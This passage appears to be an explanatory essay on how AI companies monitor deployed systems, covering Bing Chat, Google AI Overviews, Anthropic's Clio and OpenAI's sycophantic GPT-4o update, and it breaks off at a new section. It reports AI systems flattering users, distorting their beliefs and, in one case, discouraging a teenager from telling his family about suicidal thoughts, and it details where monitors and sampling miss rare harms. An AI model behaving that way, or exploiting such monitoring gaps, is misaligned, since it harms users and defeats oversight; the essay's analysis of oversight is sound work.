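More conversations were at risk than the 1% that ran to 50 messages or more, because trouble began at around 15 questions, or about 30 messages if Bing's replies count too. Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, told NPR that there were a handful of bad cases among about a million testers. He was counting only the cases that had come to light, and Microsoft did not publish a rate. If each tester had held just one conversation, 10,000 of them would have run to 50 messages or more.

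Microsoft could impose the cap quickly, without understanding the cause of the trouble. The cap also ended long conversations that were going well, and Microsoft relaxed it in steps. Windows Central's *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day* reported an increase that returned sessions to the length at which the trouble had first appeared.

Mehdi said that Microsoft had not expected hours-long, personal conversations, and that laboratory tests can find only so much. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, told NPR that this was not a responsible way to release a product to so many people. Microsoft probably could not have known how popular long chats would be, but it could still have had a few testers talk to the chatbot for two hours before the launch, at very little cost.

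By April 2023 Microsoft could do this automatically. Its experts wrote templates for risky conversations, a second chatbot played the user, and GPT-4 labelled the results using rules adapted from those for human labellers. Such simulations can reproduce long conversations if testers set them to run for enough turns.

### How many rocks should I eat?

Google tested AI Overviews on real and invented searches before launching the feature in May 2024. In a post about two weeks after the launch, Google said this testing included red teaming, checks on samples of typical queries, and trials on a proportion of search traffic. Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) adds that the company ran the feature in Search Labs, its programme for experimental products, and had raters compare results side by side.

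For AI Overviews, Google's ranking system finds pages relevant to a query, and a version of its Gemini language model writes a summary with links to them. Google says the summaries show only information that top web results support, which should keep the model from inventing facts. The best-known failure of AI Overviews came from the question "How many rocks should I eat?"

Most practical questions have many serious pages about them, so one joke among the search results does little damage. But there was no serious advice about how many rocks to eat, and Google said practically nobody had ever asked the question. One of the few pages about it was a satirical article that a geological software company had republished on its website. The ranking system found little else, and the model summarised the article as if it were serious advice.

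Google calls this a data void, meaning a subject on which the web has little good material. The overview accurately summarised its source, so it would have passed a test that only compared each statement with the linked page. In an ordinary list of results, a user would have opened the article and probably recognised the satire, but the summary removed most of the clues.

Sampling typical queries is a poor way to find such failures. If one search in a billion asks about eating rocks, a random sample of a million searches has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of including the question. But there are so many different odd questions that a search engine handling billions of queries a day regularly receives some of them. Publicity also changes how often people ask them. Once screenshots of the rock answer spread, people had a reason to ask a question that almost nobody had asked before.

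Other failures had different causes. The advice to use glue to make cheese stick to pizza came from a discussion forum, where people often post jokes alongside useful first-hand experience. The question was reasonable, but the system chose a poor source. In a few cases, the model misread a page.

Google also said that many of the circulating screenshots were fake, including some that appeared to show dangerous advice about leaving dogs in cars, smoking while pregnant, and depression. It suggested that people check by running the searches themselves. A repeated search is weak evidence either way, because the same query can produce a different summary a few seconds later. Google's records could show which screenshots were real, but outsiders cannot see them.

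### The fixes

Google said that it tries not to repair queries one at a time, and that it had looked for patterns in the errors. It made more than a dozen changes to handle whole classes of query, including ones it had not yet seen. They included:

- better detection of nonsensical queries, so that no overview appears for them
- less use of satire and humour as sources
- less use of user-generated content, such as forum posts, where it could lead to misleading advice
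- restrictions on overviews for queries where they had not proved helpful
- further limits on when overviews appear for health queries

Several of these changes control whether an overview appears, which is sensible when the web has nothing good to summarise. But they depend on the system detecting a data void, which is harder when somebody has deliberately filled it.

*How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), a *New York Times* article reprinted in The Star, describes how BBC podcast host Thomas Germain published a blog post about an invented hot-dog-eating championship in which he had beaten other technology journalists. A day later, Google named him first among such journalists and cited his victory. A Google spokesperson replied that most examples of this kind are searches people would not really make, which was also true of the question about rocks.

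### One in 7 million

In its 2024 post, Google reported finding a content policy violation on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries that produced an AI Overview. This figure covers only policy violations, so it does not measure how often AI Overviews were wrong.

The first difficulty is deciding what counts as a violation. Google described violations as overviews containing harmful, obscene or otherwise forbidden information. Its published rules for search features forbid content that could directly facilitate serious and immediate harm, along with harassment, hateful content and claims contrary to scientific or medical consensus. They do not forbid factual errors in general. One overview, for example, broke none of these rules when it wrongly said that Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987 instead of 1986.

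Advice to eat rocks contradicts medical consensus, so it should count as a policy violation, but Google did not say whether it counted it as one. Google also wrote in its 2025 document that AI Overviews follow only some of the special policies for search features, and did not fully list which ones.

The unit also matters, because Google counted unique queries, and a question typed by a million people counts once. Suppose that 7 million different queries produce 70 million searches, and that one of those queries brings up a forbidden answer, for a rate of one in 7 million unique queries. If ten people typed that query, the rate per search would also be one in 7 million. If a screenshot made it famous and 70,000 people typed it, one search in every 1,000 would show the forbidden answer.

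Removing repeated queries can noticeably change a figure, even in ordinary data. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending searches and found overviews on 13.69% of them. The share rose to 16.03% when they counted each repeated query only once. Counting queries once also hides differences between answers to the same query, since one person may see a harmless summary and the next a bad one.

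About 21 million random checks without a single violation would be needed to show, with 95% confidence, that the true violation rate is below one in 7 million, by the rule of three. Google did find some violations, and even one in the sample would raise the requirement to about 33 million checks. A person spending one minute on each of 21 million overviews would need 350,000 hours, or about 175 working years. Google published its one-in-7-million figure within weeks of the launch, which raises the question of how it checked for violations.

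A classifier could screen that many overviews, but if it caught only half of the violations, the true rate would be twice the measured one. Google's post gives the figure just after saying that the company had been watching feedback and outside reports, so some or all of the violations counted may be ones that somebody noticed. In that case, the figure is a minimum. Google published neither the sample size nor the method, and the figure is not enough to establish that harmful answers were that rare.

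### The liver-test summaries

In January 2026 the *Guardian* published an investigation into health information in AI Overviews. Its reporters ran medical searches and sent the summaries to charities and medical experts, according to Search Engine Journal's *The Guardian: Google AI Overviews Gave Misleading Health Advice*. One summary included advice for people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Anna Jewell of Pancreatic Cancer UK said this was completely incorrect and could leave patients too unwell for treatment. Another summary listed the Pap test as a test for vaginal cancer, which the head of a cancer charity said was wrong.

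The summaries about liver tests gave many numbers as the normal range but did not explain that the range depends on a patient's age, sex, ethnicity and nationality. A person with liver disease could wrongly conclude from them that a test result was normal and skip a follow-up appointment.

Google removed the overviews for two searches, which asked for the normal ranges for liver blood tests and liver function tests. Reworded queries still produced them. Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026) reported that Vanessa Hebditch of the British Liver Trust had found the same kind of summary by searching for "lft reference range" (LFT stands for liver function test). The visible fix applied to particular phrases, although Google had said in 2024 that it does not simply fix queries one by one. The company may also have been doing broader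 work.

Google disputed the findings. It first said that many of the examples were incomplete screenshots and that the summaries linked to reputable sources. After the removals, it told the technology site Gizmodo that its clinicians had reviewed the examples and that in many instances "the information was not inaccurate". Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews as Industry Goes All-In on Healthcare* (2026) also quotes Google's promise to make broad improvements where summaries lack context.

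Both sides may be right about the liver tests, because a range can be correct for the population it came from and still mislead a patient outside that population. The question did not fall into a data void, since people often look up liver results and there is plenty of good material about them. A sample of typical health queries could easily have included it. A reviewer might have passed or failed the answer, depending on whether the reviewer was told to judge its accuracy or what a patient might do after reading it.

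Google also argued that AI Overviews are about as accurate as featured snippets, the short web page extracts it has long shown above its results. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) makes that comparison less reassuring. It examined 1,508 real queries about baby care and pregnancy and found that when both features appeared on the same page, their information was inconsistent in 33% of cases.

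### How accurate AI Overviews were in 2026

Researchers have since tested AI Overviews on thousands of questions, using three different standards. The startup Oumi, working for *The New York Times*, checked short factual answers against known correct answers. Xu and colleagues checked whether the linked pages supported each claim. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) graded health answers against criteria that doctors had written for each question.

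| Study | Questions | Standard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oumi, reported by The Star | 4,326 factual questions, asked in October 2025 and February 2026 | Matches the known answer | 85% correct, then 91% |
| Xu and colleagues | 55,393 trending searches, March–April 2026 | Linked pages support the claim | 89.0% of 98,020 claims supported |
| Agnoli and colleagues | 3,611 health questions, September 2026 | Meets the doctors' criteria | 38.2% of available points |

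Oumi's test shows a real improvement after Google moved to its Gemini 3 model. Google objected that the questions came from an OpenAI benchmark that itself contains errors, and that they do not resemble what people search for. The second objection is fair, and it affects the article's estimate of tens of millions of wrong answers an hour, which appears to apply the 9% error rate to all of Google's 5 trillion searches a year, as if every search produced an overview. If only 13.7% did, as in the trending searches, the figure would be about 7 million an hour, assuming that overviews are wrong as often for ordinary searches as for benchmark questions.

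As accuracy improved, the links supported the answers less often. In October, 37% of the correct answers in Oumi's test cited pages that did not fully support them, and by February 56% did. In the study of trending searches, the linked pages did not support 11.0% of claims, including 7.0% that did not appear in the pages at all and 2.7% that the pages directly contradicted. Some of the missing support may have been on social media pages that the researchers did not collect, which could lower the total to about 5.3%. Health had the highest share of supported claims, at nearly 95%, but that figure comes from only 74 overviews.

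Agnoli and colleagues found much weaker support on their longer and harder health questions, estimating that the linked pages supported about 57% of cited statements (95% confidence interval 45% to 69%). They also found almost no relationship between how well the links supported an answer and how well it met the doctors' criteria, so checking the links is a poor way to judge health advice.

Their most useful result for monitoring comes from checking for errors in two ways. Of the 861 overviews checked against a general criterion of having no factual errors, 93.4% passed. For 2,065 overviews, doctors had named in advance at least one specific claim that would be inaccurate or potentially harmful, and 22.2% of these overviews made such a claim. One of the named errors was advice to check blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. Among overviews that passed the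 general check, 28% failed a specific one.

A classifier with a broad instruction to look for false medical advice could miss the same errors. Some of the flagged claims also seem to break Google's rule against content that contradicts medical consensus, so the one-in-7-million figure is harder to accept as a measure of harm.

The 22.2% rate applies only to questions for which doctors had foreseen a specific mistake, not to all health searches. The questions came from a test for chatbots and averaged 44 words, far longer than most searches, though the main conclusions held for the shorter ones. A language model, GPT-4.1, graded the answers and agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agreed with one another. However, AI Overviews referred people to care with suitable urgency for 94.9% of 413 emergency questions.

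Common Sense Media, an American children's advocacy group, got a much worse result when it tested how Google responds to young people in crisis. Between May and July 2026, its researchers used accounts set up for an 11-year-old and a 15-year-old to test AI Overviews and AI Mode, a chatbot built into Google Search. The group's report, *Google Search*, states that 214 prompts for each feature clearly called for a helpline or medical referral. AI Overviews gave one in 58% of these cases and AI Mode in 77%. AI Overviews responded suitably to 71% of explicit statements of suicidal intent and about half of indirect ones.

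According to Digital Trends' *Google rejects alarming report that says its Search AI tools are unsafe*, Google said it could not reproduce many of the responses and that the tests did not reliably measure safety. The prompts imitated children's questions but were not a sample of their real searches, so the rate in everyday use may differ from 58%. The gap between AI Mode and AI Overviews is harder to dismiss because both received the same kinds of prompt. AI Mode often did better because it took earlier messages in a session into account, whereas AI Overviews treated each search separately.

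Since May 2026, every AI Overview has had a box for follow-up questions that takes the user into AI Mode. A single search can now easily turn into a long conversation, which is where Bing Chat went wrong.

### Why outsiders found what monitoring had missed

Google's clinicians checked whether the liver summaries were inaccurate and whether good websites supported them, while the liver charity that reviewed them for the *Guardian* considered what a worried patient might do after reading them. A company can review millions of summaries and miss those that could lead patients to make harmful decisions if it hasn't instructed its reviewers or trained its classifiers to look for them.

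The log is little help in spotting bad answers, because a person who reads a misleading range, feels reassured and closes the page leaves much the same record as someone who got a good answer. Clicks used to provide some evidence of which sources people found useful, but people now click less. Xu and colleagues cite a randomised experiment in which AI Overviews cut clicks on ordinary results by 38%.

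Users seldom complain about errors they cannot see. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2026) argues that fluent, confident writing gives people no sign that anything is wrong. A patient whose diagnosis comes months late may never connect the delay with a search, and doctors who suspect a connection may be unable to check it. The paper describes a 60-year-old man who replaced table salt with sodium bromide after consulting ChatGPT, and went to hospital with paranoia and hallucinations. His doctors could not retrieve the conversation, so they never learned exactly what ChatGPT had told him.

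Companies also have a conflict of interest when they report on themselves, because they decide which harms are worth reporting. DeVerna and colleagues therefore argue that independent researchers should have continuing access to the systems, but they do not measure how much harm companies overlook.

These cases do not show that outsiders find more failures than companies do, because newspapers publish what they find, while Google may have found and corrected many bad summaries without telling anyone. Microsoft identified the problem with long chats partly from its own usage data, although reporters supplied the most alarming examples.

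Outsiders also struggle to measure how much a failure matters. The *Guardian* could show that the liver summaries existed, but only Google can count how many people saw them, and its replies to the press did not include that number.

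## Clio, Anthropic's system for finding unexpected uses

Reviewers and classifiers tend to miss dangers that nobody has told them to look for, as may have happened with Google's liver-test summaries. Staff could search for such dangers by reading conversations at random, but many are private and some are distressing.

Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, built a system called Clio that uses language models to read conversations. It groups the conversations by subject and gives analysts descriptions of the groups instead of the conversations themselves (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, *Clio*, 2024). Anthropic now calls the system Anthropic Insights.

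### From one conversation to a map

Suppose a user named Ruth cannot afford to renew her heart prescription until payday. Her dog takes tablets with the same drug name on the box, so she asks Claude how many of them equal one of hers. Suppose also that Anthropic has no classifier for people who take their pets' medicine, because nobody there has thought of it.

Clio first extracts facets, which are attributes of a conversation such as its length, language or subject. Ordinary code can count the messages, but a Claude model has to read the conversation to work out what the user wants. *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (2025) reproduces the prompt for this step. The model must answer in at most two sentences, leave out names, places and all other proper nouns, and be specific about anything harmful. It might summarize Ruth's conversation as "The user wants to know whether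 a pet's heart medicine can replace a human prescription, and in what amount."

Another model turns that summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. Real embeddings usually have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. If Ruth's summary is at (2, 3) and a question about taking a horse's painkiller is at (2, 4), they are 1 unit apart. A request to fix a computer program, at (9, 1), is about 7 units from Ruth's.

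Clio then groups the embeddings with a standard method called k-means clustering, where k is the number of groups. The program places k centres among the points and assigns each point to the nearest centre. It moves each centre to the average position of its points, then reassigns the points, and repeats these two steps until the groups settle. The aim is to make the sum of squared distances between points and their centres as small as possible:

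Σ ‖xᵢ − c(i)‖²

Here xᵢ is the embedding of conversation i and c(i) is the centre of its cluster. Nobody has to name the clusters in advance, so one about pet medicine can form even if nobody was looking for it. But k-means puts every conversation in some cluster, even if it fits badly. If only three people had asked about pet medicine, their questions would probably end up in a larger cluster about prescriptions or sick dogs.

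A model then reads a sample from each cluster and writes a title and a short description. Ruth's cluster might get the title "Ask about taking medicines prescribed for animals". Because a large run produces thousands of clusters, Clio groups them into broader categories, using k-means again, and a model names each category. An analyst could find Ruth's cluster by opening "Health advice" and then "Medicine doses and substitutes".

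The analyst can also explore the clusters on a two-dimensional map and colour them by size, growth or safety classifier score. Without reading Ruth's message, the analyst could notice a fast-growing cluster about pet medicine with hardly any flags, which would suggest a hazard that the existing safeguards did not cover.

### Privacy layers and tests

Tamkin and colleagues define private information broadly. It includes anything that could identify a small group, such as a village of 100 people or a business with 15 staff. Clio has four layers of protection:

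1. The model that summarises each conversation leaves out private details.
2. Clio discards clusters with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
3. The model that describes each cluster leaves out private details.
4. Another model checks the descriptions and removes any cluster that still contains private information.

The first layer should remove Ruth's name and village. If it failed, the village would still be unlikely to appear in a description of a cluster containing many people's questions.

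Tamkin and colleagues audited the layers on 5,000 real conversations and found no private information in the final clusters. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because 5,000 conversations produce far fewer clusters. If there were 100, up to 3% of clusters could still contain private details, by the rule of three.

Anthropic later asked privacy specialists at Imperial College London to attack a set of clusters before it published them. It did not hire anyone to read the underlying chats.

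Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports that two weeks of testing identified no users but linked one cluster to a popular open-source project, because the cluster's description had kept some of the project's distinctive wording. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested Clio's privacy layers on a local copy with synthetic medical chats and recovered private details in up to 65% of cases. Anthropic acknowledged this risk but considers it impractical to exploit.

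Clio's protections come with no mathematical guarantee. *Urania* (2025) presents a similar system that has one, called differential privacy. In its basic form, the guarantee limits how much any one conversation can change the chance of a given output:

P(output with the conversation) ≤ e^ε × P(output without it)

If ε is 0.1, including Ruth's conversation can make any particular output at most about 11% more likely. The same guarantee would protect a lone user planning an attack, since the published results would look almost the same without that user's conversations.

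To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 synthetic chats in several languages. They divided broad categories into narrower ones and generated chats for each, so they knew where every chat belonged. Clio recovered the broad categories with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. Real conversations are probably messier, and sorting chats into broad categories is easier than isolating a small dangerous group.

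Running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost an estimated $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent each. A person spending one minute on each conversation would need about ten months of full-time work.

### How Anthropic uses Clio for safety

Anthropic removes some of Clio's privacy layers when it uses the system to look for misuse. The table compares these runs with those that keep all the layers, as Tamkin and colleagues described them in 2024.

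| | Research | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Small clusters | Discarded | Kept |
| Final privacy check of clusters | Yes | No |
| Results traceable to accounts | No | Yes |
| Traffic from developers' own software | Excluded | Partly included |

Only a few authorised staff can see the safety results. If a cluster looks suspicious, they can read flagged conversations and investigate the accounts. Anthropic does not automatically ban accounts because of a cluster.

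Clio's clearest successes involved coordinated accounts. In one large cluster, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but together they showed a network producing spam, and Anthropic banned it. In another, many accounts used the same complicated prompt structure to get sexually explicit role-play. Clio also drew attention to accounts reselling access to Claude. Some of these users had varied their wording enough to evade a simple text search, but their requests still had similar meanings, so Clio placed them close together.

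Anthropic also ran Clio when it thought unexpected uses were likely. In October 2024 it released a version of Claude that could operate a computer, and ran Clio on a large sample of conversations in which Claude used this ability. Before that year's US elections, it used Claude to select conversations about politics and voting, then clustered them with Clio. Most of the election-related activity that Anthropic removed was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which its rules forbid.

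These cases show that Clio can find abuse that nobody has described in detail beforehand. They are weaker evidence that it can find a wholly new kind of danger, because spam, explicit content and campaigning were already against Anthropic's rules. Tamkin and colleagues reported that the computer-use run helped staff improve safeguards and act against accounts, but they named no harm that Clio was the first to reveal.

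Third, Anthropic used Clio to check its safety classifiers. A Claude model gave each conversation in a random sample a concern score from 1 to 5, and the researchers compared each cluster's average score with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71, so the two measures broadly agreed, with some informative exceptions.

The classifiers flagged too many requests for help with CVs, perhaps because CVs are full of personal details. They also flagged harmless programming questions related to security and combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons characters. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text. They flagged 60% of conversations in a cluster of requests for an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% in a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes.

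A company can use this to look for false negatives. However, the researchers treated the concern score, which came from another language model, as the correct answer. If Claude and the classifiers both overlooked the same danger, the comparison would not reveal it.

### Why a lone dangerous user does not appear

In a research run, Clio discards clusters with too few accounts, so one person's unusual and dangerous request cannot form its own cluster. The limit also hides small groups. If the minimum were 50 conversations in a sample of 250,000, a danger present in one conversation in 100,000 would appear two or three times, far too few to form a publishable cluster. Anthropic sometimes merges undersized clusters, but the merged description may cover several unrelated activities.

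After the Imperial College audit, Anthropic said it planned to raise the minimum number of users substantially in future studies. That would better protect people from being identified, but it would also make rare dangers even harder to find.

Clio's safety runs keep small clusters, but Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse, because it looks for patterns across many conversations. Sampling makes this harder. If Clio samples 1 million of 100 million conversations, a single dangerous one has a 1% chance of being included. Even for a user with 20 such conversations, the chance that at least one is included is only about 18%.

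Anthropic therefore has a companion system that examines one user at a time. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues described it in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* in February 2025. A model first summarises each interaction, reducing up to hundreds of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) to a few hundred. It then reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from the same user, and writes a report on that person's activity. The report includes a harm rating and cites specific interactions that staff can check.

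A request to click a button on a website may be a software test or part of a scheme to defraud advertisers. Hundreds of summaries from one account can help show which. The model has a list of harms and instructions to flag anything else that is plainly harmful. It flagged attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives, which the list did not specifically cover.

Staff compared a sample of the summaries of individual interactions with the originals and judged 96% accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether harm was present. Sumers and colleagues found the reports on whole accounts highly reliable in practice, but said the quality of these reports is harder to measure.

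### Errors by the model that reads the conversations

Clio's results depend on a language model's interpretation. The model can miss sarcasm, misunderstand slang or invent details, and analysts doing research cannot open the conversation to check. In the original tests, about 3% of conversations did not clearly fit the description of their cluster. Those tests covered only the topics of conversations, so Anthropic warns against citing them as evidence that Clio is accurate about Claude's behaviour or a user's feelings.

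Clio's prompts also favour clusters that clearly describe harmful behaviour, which helps analysts notice real dangers but produces more false alarms. Anthropic's guidance gives the example of ordinary legal help being described as "uncredentialed legal advice" in a cluster's description. Ruth's cluster could get a title about the reckless misuse of animal drugs even if most people in it only wanted to know whether the idea was safe.

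A badly worded question can make Clio report problems that do not exist. If researchers ask what Claude did wrong in each conversation and do not allow the answer "nothing", the model will find a fault every time. Cluster sizes are also unreliable, because two runs on the same data produce different groups. Anthropic therefore recommends using a classifier with fixed categories to measure how common something is, and using clusters to understand what those cases look like.

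These problems affected a pilot in which outside researchers designed their own studies. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), teams from Stanford University, the University of Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, each studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. They first tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats that they could read. Some questions that worked there produced misleading categories when applied to Claude users' conversations, which are of different kinds. Anthropic removed one question's results from the Oxford data because it strongly suspected that the question's wording had led to misleading descriptions.

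Some clusters in the pilot showed people breaking Anthropic's rules, for example by seeking guidance on a prohibited activity. Anthropic shared most of these clusters with the researchers but altered or removed descriptions of how users got around its safeguards. The changes affected less than 5% of clusters and conversations in each study. Anthropic routinely sends its safety staff aggregated data on such violations.

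### Measuring risk in real conversations

Several studies since 2025 have used Clio to measure how often a particular risk occurs. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) examined the values Claude expressed in its answers. It drew on 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 that called for subjective judgement. A model extracted 3,307 different values, and human reviewers judged that these matched the conversations 98.8% of the time.

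The most common values, such as helpfulness and professionalism, were unsurprising. A few rare ones, including "dominance" and "amorality", were the opposite of what Anthropic intended. Most of these appeared in about 0.01% of the sample, or roughly 30 conversations each. The researchers passed them to safety teams as possible jailbreaks, in which users trick a model into ignoring its rules. The open-ended search was useful here, although Huang and colleagues did not report how many of the suspected jailbreaks were real.

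Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) measured how often Claude was sycophantic, meaning that it agreed or praised too readily, and led to changes in training. Researchers sampled 1 million conversations, reduced them to about 639,000 from separate users, and found about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships, and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate was 18% when users pushed back against Claude's answer, twice as high as when they did not.

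Anthropic used the patterns to write artificial conversations about relationships for training newer models. It then gave those models the beginnings of real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. On relationship questions, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. Other parts of the training had also changed, so Anthropic could not say how much of the improvement came from the new data.

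Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 for signs that Claude might distort users' beliefs, values or actions. Their method had four stages:

1. A small model screened out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical work.
2. A larger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each kind of risk.
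3. The larger model summarised the behaviour behind each rating.
4. Clio's clustering grouped the summaries.

The most common severe risk was that Claude might distort a user's view of reality, for instance by confirming an imagined conspiracy. This risk occurred in 0.076% of conversations, which would be about 76,000 a day out of 100 million. Moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds occurred in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of use.

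The small percentages should be treated with caution. The screening model missed slightly more than 10% of relevant conversations. The larger model's ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time, but the scale had only four levels, and this measure accepts a "moderate" case rated as "severe". If the model wrongly rated 1 harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors would make up about two thirds of a 0.076% rate. The screening also removed conversations in which users showed malicious intent, so the figures do not cover people seeking to harm others.

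In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, Sharma and colleagues found that those with moderate or severe risk received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Users may approve of an answer because it tells them what they want to hear, which is another reason Microsoft's mostly positive ratings for Bing Chat were a poor guide to safety.

Most of these studies exclude business customers, which leaves a large gap. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) partly fills it by analyzing 998,481 tool calls made by software that developers had built on Claude. A tool call is a step in which Claude runs code, sends a message or otherwise uses another program. A model scored each call's risk from 1 to 10, and Clio grouped similar calls.

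Most actions were low-risk, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. The riskiest cluster that Anthropic listed, with an average score of 6.0, involved hiding code in legitimate-looking software to steal access keys. Another, which averaged 4.8, involved moving containers of metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals in laboratories. Anthropic suspects that many of the riskiest clusters were tests, but could not tell from the data. It also could not reliably connect separate actions into a sequence, so it could not follow a plan made of harmless-looking steps. Averages can also hide dangerous actions. A cluster with 99 actions scored 1 and one scored 10 averages only 1.09.

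Other companies have similar systems. Google used Urania to study image requests in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (2026), but the aim was to understand usage rather than risk. In OpenAI's study, Williams and colleagues measured risk by comparing real ChatGPT traffic with the company's tests.

### The danger of surveillance

Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that a tool like Clio could threaten privacy and civil liberties. Even if it never identifies a person, it could reveal something sensitive about a community. Its existence may also make users trust an assistant less. The civil-society experts Anthropic consulted asked about government access to the data.

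Anthropic's precautions include limits on who can use Clio and how long it keeps data, and Clio does not support analysis by location. Tamkin and colleagues defend publishing the method partly by arguing that the underlying techniques were already widely available. That is a reasonable answer to the worry that publication would help others build such a tool, but it does not settle whether a company should use one on its own users' conversations.

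Most of Clio's protections are choices a company can reverse, as Anthropic does for its safety runs. Anthropic's election monitoring began by selecting conversations about politics and voting. A government looking for its critics could begin the same way. At Clio's 2024 prices, sorting a million conversations would cost it about $500.

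## OpenAI's estimates of distress and delusion among ChatGPT users

Anthropic built Clio to find uses that nobody had thought to look for. In early 2025, OpenAI's investigators were searching ChatGPT conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of psychological distress, according to *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). The *New York Times* article is based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

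OpenAI had an early warning in March 2025, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders received a series of puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them. Altman asked colleagues to look into it.

A few emails cannot show how common a problem is. But the people who wrote these were delighted with ChatGPT, so a system that looked for complaints or bad ratings would have counted them as satisfied.

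### The flattering update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. When one user asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential.

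The update had passed OpenAI's checks. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists four main kinds:

- automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat quality and personality
- "vibe checks", in which experienced staff talk to the model and judge how it behaves
- safety tests, mostly of direct harm by malicious users, with some questions on suicide and health
- an A/B test, in which a small number of users get the new version and the company compares their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users

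None of the tests that decided a launch measured sycophancy. Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022.

User ratings helped cause the fault. In the last stage of training, the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

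In an invented example, an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the ratings make up 30% of the total, the honest answer scores higher overall, by 0.71 to 0.69. Raising their share to 40% puts the flattering answer ahead, by 0.72 to 0.68, and the training starts to favour flattery.

The A/B test also relied on users' approval, so it could not catch a model that had learned in training to please people. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred this version and were more likely to come back to it daily.

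The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought the new version felt off. But the test results were good, and OpenAI launched the update because the users who had tried it liked it. It later called this the wrong decision. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told the *Times* that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss it. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal review.

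By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded from user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours. Monitoring after release caught the problem quickly, partly because users found the flattery absurd and complained loudly.

The restored version, from late March, was also too sycophantic, as Altman had said publicly, but OpenAI kept it because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier versions. The company promised to test for sycophancy before each launch and to treat personality problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the metrics were good.

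In March, Adam Raine, a California teenager, began talking to ChatGPT about suicide, and he died in April. ChatGPT sometimes suggested a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from telling his family. By November 2025, the *Times* had found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. The newspaper could not tell from these cases how many others there were.

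### The October estimates

OpenAI published its first estimates in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* on 27 October 2025. According to MyJoyOnline, Altman had recently put ChatGPT's weekly users at 800 million, so critics pointed out that even tiny percentages could mean hundreds of thousands of people.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People, out of 800 million | Share of messages |
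|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

One person can show several signs, so adding the rows together would count some people more than once. The two suicide percentages also use different definitions. The figure for users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

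These are weekly rates, which alone can't establish how many people talked about suicide over a year. The total could be anywhere from 1.2 million, if the same people did so every week, to about 62 million, if they were different people each week.

### Counting a rare condition

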